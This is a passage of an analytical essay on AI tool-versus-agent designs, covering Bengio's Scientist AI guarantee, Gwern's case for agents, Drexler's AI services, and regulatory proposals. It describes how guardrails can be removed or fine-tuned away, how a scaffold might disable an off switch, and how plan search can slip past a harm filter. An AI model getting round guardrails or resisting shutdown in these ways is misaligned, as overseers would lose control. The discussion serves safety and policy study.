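Both terms are defined by sorting predictors into bands with similar training error. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction. To take invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in every band, and training could multiply the fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof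 is short, because a limit that holds within every band also holds for the average across bands. The argument therefore depends on whether the two terms are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be tiny because a serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot allows serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this estimate does, and it is a poor assumption for a neural network. The same weights produce every answer, so one false belief about mental illness could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

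They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Nobody can calculate either term directly. Researchers could refute a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim. The safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the starting assumptions or the data, and that a guardrail using the ideal probabilities would keep the total risk acceptable. The guardrail assumption could fail if many individually acceptable answers add up to something harmful.

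The guarantee addresses the claim that the trained model has no dangerous goals of its own. It excludes misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agentic scaffolds that people build on the predictor. It does not support the claim that nobody can build an agent from the predictor.

### Three actions and one honest predictor

A guardrail in this design compares the risk of an action with the risk of doing nothing. It measures both in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, and blocks the action if its risk is higher by at least a threshold amount.

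Suppose a user has a goal and three actions are available. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that each action will reach the goal and the probability that it will cause harm. Doing nothing carries a 1% chance of harm. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of harm | Excess log-odds of harm | Below a threshold of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1% | 0 | Yes |
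| B | 0.55 | 2% | 0.70 | Yes |
| C | 0.70 | 20% | 3.21 | No |

For C, the excess is ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 3.21. The scaffold discards C and picks B, the more promising of the two that remain. It carries out B, adds the result to the context and queries the predictor about the next set of actions. The system is now an agent, although the predictor has only estimated probabilities.

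A user who deletes the check gets C, and the predictor's answers are as honest as before. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warned in 2025 that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent this way.

Subgoals that nobody chose can enter in the same way. If disabling the off switch would make the user's goal more likely, an honest predictor will report that, and a scaffold that picks the action with the highest probability will disable the switch. This can happen even if the predictor has no drive for self-preservation. Scientist AI could therefore prevent implicit agency and still leave step 4 true of a badly built scaffold. The guardrail can stop this if its designers count the loss of human control as a harm, which is one of the examples Bengio and colleagues give.

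### Can someone build an agent by accident?

The 2025 paper prompted an exchange on the forum LessWrong, where Raymond D argued that it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. His example was a classifier that rates chess moves, much like the network that Ruoss and colleagues built. He also thought people could easily scaffold an agent out of an oracle by accident, since a consistent causal path from the oracle's answers to the world would be enough, even without a feedback loop. He agreed that people can choose to create agents, but wasn't sure that they could "easily choose not to".

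The defender was mattmacdermott, whose username matches the name of Matt MacDermott, a co-author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. He said the paper's arguments were Bengio's views, and in giving his own he placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's stock price, which he thought would almost certainly become a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for current language models is many steps from that end, and training that scores each output directly, regardless of its effects, is at the other. An agent might still emerge from such training, or somebody might add a scaffold, but he thought that having the choice not to add one was an important difference.

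He also answered a commenter who said that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. An agent's outputs depend on how people will respond, because training has selected them to bring something about. An oracle's outputs depend on what is true. In the three-action example, suppose the user always does the opposite of what an adviser suggests. An adviser that wanted C would have to speak against it, whereas the honest predictor would still report 0.70. (This sets aside predictions that make themselves true.)

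The difference is real, but it concerns the predictor on its own. mattmacdermott accepted that a scaffold with a feedback loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long-term reinforcement learning does. He was much less worried about an oracle that writes a plan for people to follow. Raymond D's accidental agent is most plausible where somebody has automated the response to the predictor's answers. A program that places an order whenever a forecast passes some level already chooses actions, even if whoever connected the forecast to the order never called it an agent.

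### Bengio's own agent

Bengio himself intends to build an agent from the predictor. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he could have explained better how his non-agentic predictor relates to agents. The host, Rob Wiblin, recalled an old criticism, much like Tallinn's, that it would be too easy to turn such a predictor into an agent. Bengio plans to do that deliberately, by having the predictor estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

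An agent could also help the system learn. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system which never acts can't reliably tell causes from correlations. Bengio answers in the interview that a predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. A scaffold could then use the predictor's probabilities to choose the most informative experiment, with a guardrail to reject harmful ones.

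Bengio would have one network both propose actions and estimate their harm, rather than put a separately trained agent behind the guardrail. Every neural network makes mistakes, and a separate agent trained by reinforcement learning could discover which harmful actions the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. With a single network, the developers control how it learns both tasks, so they can avoid optimising the choice of actions where the harm estimates are unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, so the scaffold could reject an action when the harm estimate was too doubtful. He believes the mathematics behind the predictor can then give the agent the same kind of guarantee, that it has a vanishingly small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord.

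Joint training would remove an opponent that has learned to beat the guardrail, but the guardrail could still pass harmful plans. A scaffold that compares a million possible plans and picks the most promising one that passes will tend to find plans whose harm the network has underestimated, even if nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone. The uncertainty estimates help only if they are high for the plans the network misjudges.

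The theorem published in July 2026 doesn't cover this agent. LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a full version would need about as much computing power as the leading models, more than his non-profit could pay for. He also said the guarantee would not stop someone from removing the guardrail or telling the AI "fend for yourself", and that preventing this would take international agreements.

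## Whether tool designs can withstand the demand for agents

A system that waits for a person to approve each action is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will therefore choose agents even if tools are safer. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, so anyone who sticks to tools will be behind in intelligence as well as in speed and cost.

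### The person as the bottleneck

His economic argument runs as follows:

1. People want results, and pay for information only because it helps to get them. A driver wants to arrive, and would happily skip the directions.
2. A person who approves every action adds delay, expense and mistakes.
3. As the AI gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time.
4. In markets and wars, those who drop the approval step will beat those who keep it.

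Step 3 is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a process becomes *k* times faster, the speed of the whole process is multiplied by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose an AI takes five minutes to work out an action and a person takes another five to approve it. A model that is ten times faster cuts the ten-minute cycle to 5.5 minutes, and no model can cut it below five while the person still approves each action. Dropping approval would have doubled the speed of the process with the old model, but with the new one it makes the process eleven times faster, cutting it from 5.5 minutes to half a minute. The temptation to drop approval therefore grows as models improve.

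Gwern supports step 2 with "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

Chess suits the argument unusually well because the rules are fixed and a lost game does little damage. Trading is a more mixed case. A firm that trades in microseconds can't have a person approve every order, but in 2012 faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern cites this loss to show how hard it is for people to step in once a system runs without them. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the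 pressure to adopt them to remain.

Step 4 also depends on people approving actions one at a time. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, but not in strategy, where decisions are less urgent and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. In the example above, a person who approves ten actions together in the same five minutes cuts the average cycle to one minute, which achieves most of the gain. However, the system carries out actions on its own between approvals, so people keep control over the plan but the system is no longer a pure tool.

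### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's other argument, which he considers more important, is that some data and computations are far more useful than others, so a system that chooses among them will learn more from the same resources. Choosing well means picking actions for their results. The most intelligent systems will therefore have learned to act, even if their makers want only answers from them.

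Suppose a system must find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. It needs roughly a thousand test results if it is given them at random temperatures, but only ten if it picks each temperature itself, because it can then halve the range with every test. Gwern finds the same kind of advantage at many levels, from networks that choose which part of an image to examine to programs that design other networks. His best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

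However, most of these "actions" happen inside a computer. A network that selects where to look in an image affects nothing outside the computer, and a tool can recommend the ten melting tests for a technician to run. That would be slower, so the economic argument for agents still applies. AlphaGo is harder to dismiss, but Ruoss and colleagues' chess network became a strong player by learning to predict ratings produced by Stockfish, an engine that searches for winning moves. A predictor can evidently acquire much of the skill of a more agent-like system.

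Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to answer questions and do nothing else. If *T* is the set of strategies open to a tool and *A* is the larger set open to an agent, then for any score *V*

$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers get whatever agent their training produces. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and he admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

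The result also depends on what *V* counts. Say an agent earns $100 per task and a tool earns $60, but the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each task of causing $200,000 of damage. On average the agent then loses $100 per task. A company that has to pay for the damage should use the tool, and a company that can leave the damage to strangers will make more money with the agent. (A perfect agent would foresee the damage and hold back, which rescues the proof by assuming that somebody has already made the agent safe.)

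The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed the link between agency and intelligence in 2023. Training a large language model takes too many small adjustments for the model to act in the world and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing power behind a chatbot such as GPT-3.5. On his view, most of the intelligence comes from a large, static predictor, and a thin layer on top turns it into a chatbot or an agent. He didn't dispute that people would build agents or find them useful.

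Barak's figure describes the early chatbots, and reinforcement learning has since become a major stage of training. He still has a good answer to the claim that a tool must be less intelligent. But his answer also suggests that it will be hard to keep tools from becoming agents, because if agency is a thin layer, anyone who has the predictor can add it easily, much as Golubev and colleagues did with a downloaded model.

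### Services instead of one general agent

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks most people who worry about superintelligence are wrong to picture a single general agent. His 2019 report describes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task with limited time and resources. Because one of these services is developing new services, he argues, together they could do anything a general agent could, and companies and armies would have no practical reason to build one.

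"Cure cancer" is a standard example of a dangerous instruction, since a superintelligent agent might kidnap people to experiment on. No laboratory treats curing cancer as one task. Some people develop techniques, others run experiments or compare proposals, and regulators and patients have a say. AI could take over the technical jobs one by one. Human oversight would remain, partly because the law already requires it in medical research.

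Drexler expects a general agent to arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want one and the AI services he describes would make it easier to build. He also warns that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

The main criticism is a dilemma that Ngo (2019) set out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Ngo gave his own essay as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would divide that work. People would also have to understand how the parts fit together, and networks that learn their own internal organisation usually outperform those people design piece by piece.

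Ngo also doubted that people would keep control of strategy. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep paying them. The company may then merge its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler expects senior people to hold on to their authority. They probably will try, but their companies could lose business to competitors that have handed authority to AI.

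Language models support Ngo's view of how general a single system can be. One network now translates, summarises and writes code, tasks for which Drexler had imagined separate specialised systems. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had made general agents easier to reach than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them, but he has kept the rest of his position. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and argues that AI can work as large human projects do, where some systems propose plans, people choose one, and other systems carry out limited parts of it. He interprets recent "agentic" products as ways of organising such tasks.

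In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first appear as a set of interacting services. Coding agents fit that description fairly well, since somebody usually gives them a defined job and can inspect the result. OpenClaw, a general assistant that people left running day and night, fits it badly and is close to the kind of product for which Drexler saw little demand.

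### What the companies built

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. That December, Google announced Project Mariner, which browses the web for a user. OpenAI released a similar product, Operator, in January 2025 and added its abilities to ChatGPT in July as "ChatGPT agent". Anthropic and OpenAI also launched the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in the first half of 2025.

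At Davos in 2025, Bengio said companies were investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work "irresistible" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

Microsoft shows how strong that pressure is. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued for what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that serves human purposes, works within limits and does not have a high degree of autonomy. A year earlier Microsoft had announced tools for customers to build autonomous agents, along with ten ready-made agents for jobs in sales, finance and customer service, and was selling their partial autonomy as a feature. The two positions are compatible if the agents stay within narrow jobs, since Suleyman objects to AI with open-ended freedom to act.

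Gwern was right, then, about what people would want. But to know whether they needed agents to get the benefits, we would have to compare agents with tools that had received similar investment. Some of the most valuable AI systems only predict. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists do the experiments. It used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 did, according to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

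The products also allow for some human approval. By default, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands that could change something. Users can turn these requests off, and those who want the agent to work overnight have a reason to do so.

### Restricting the questions and the connections

If the demand for agents persists, a tool's makers could try to stop customers from wrapping it in agent scaffolds. LawZero plans to restrict what people may ask. Fornasiere and colleagues think two rules might be enough for a safe public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask only in "fact mode", the form that the training data reserves for established information, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave. The second rule is meant to block questions such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would act as a guardrail by filtering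 out dangerous questions.

These rules would stop a scaffold like AutoGPT, which in effect asks the model what a capable assistant would do next. They would do less against a scaffold that gets its list of possible actions elsewhere, perhaps from an ordinary language model, and asks only factual questions, such as "If this command runs, will the program pass its tests?" These questions don't mention an agent, but their answers are all the scaffold needs to pick a command, as in the example of the three actions, which leaves the harm filter as the only check.

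Under a stricter rule, a tool would refuse any question about what to do. Aguirre mentions oracles that "shy away from answering action-oriented questions" and training that leaves a model poor at planning as ways to keep a capable system from becoming autonomous. Either would make the system harder to wrap in an agent scaffold, but would also rule out much of what people want from a tool, including the recommended actions in Karnofsky's original proposal.

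A company that runs a model on its own computers can also forbid certain scaffolds in its terms of use, limit how many requests a customer sends, and close accounts. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside scaffolds such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, but developers could still connect them to Claude by paying for each request. The block shows that a provider can recognise and refuse a particular scaffold, though it only changed the price of wrapping Claude. A provider that sells agents has no commercial reason to prevent wrapping altogether.

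Neither kind of restriction holds once a model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own machine, where no provider sees the questions, counts the requests or can close the account. A filter that sits outside the model isn't part of the download. If the developer trained the model itself to refuse, the new owner can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't recall the copies. Aguirre concludes that regulators should assume people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model, and he would give open-weight models no exemption from safety rules. He adds that even private models will spread unless their owners protect them very well.

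### Making autonomy expensive

Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of powerful technology, would use the law to change companies' incentives to build agents. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he uses "Tool AI" to mean controllable AI that avoids this combination. His definition is broader than Karnofsky's because it can include a self-driving car, which acts without approval but does only one thing.

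| Kind of system | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Liability under Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes, at driving | Ordinary |
| Modest personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary |
| Powerful question-answerer | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
| Full artificial general intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict |

Under ordinary liability, a victim usually has to show that the company was at fault. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm regardless. Aguirre would also let victims pursue every company responsible, with criminal penalties for individuals in some cases. A developer could escape strict liability by proving that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Strict liability would make the company pay for the $200,000 of damage the agent causes in the earlier example, which makes the tool the better investment.

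The third row of the table is the weak point. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". A user could move a powerful question-answerer from the third row to the fourth in an afternoon by adding a scaffold. If regulators are to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can, a developer shouldn't qualify for the lower liability merely because its model was passive at release. The developer would have to show that others can't easily wrap the model in a scaffold, which is difficult for a model behind a filter and probably impossible for one with published weights. Strict liability also has little effect on an anonymous user with no money.

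The Future of Life Institute still campaigns for this approach. In March 2026 it published a declaration supporting "trustworthy and controllable AI tools", and on its podcast Aguirre has argued for tools built for specific purposes, with liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model.

Besides using liability, Aguirre's plan would cap computing power at 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a system and 10<sup>20</sup> per second to run one. The largest models need specialised chips that only a few companies make, and those chips could be designed to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. Governments would then have some control even over a published model, as long as it was too large to run on ordinary hardware. Aguirre expects that control to weaken. He cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given standard of image recognition fell by a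 factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of running language models, then in five years an agent that needs a hundred chips today would need about one.
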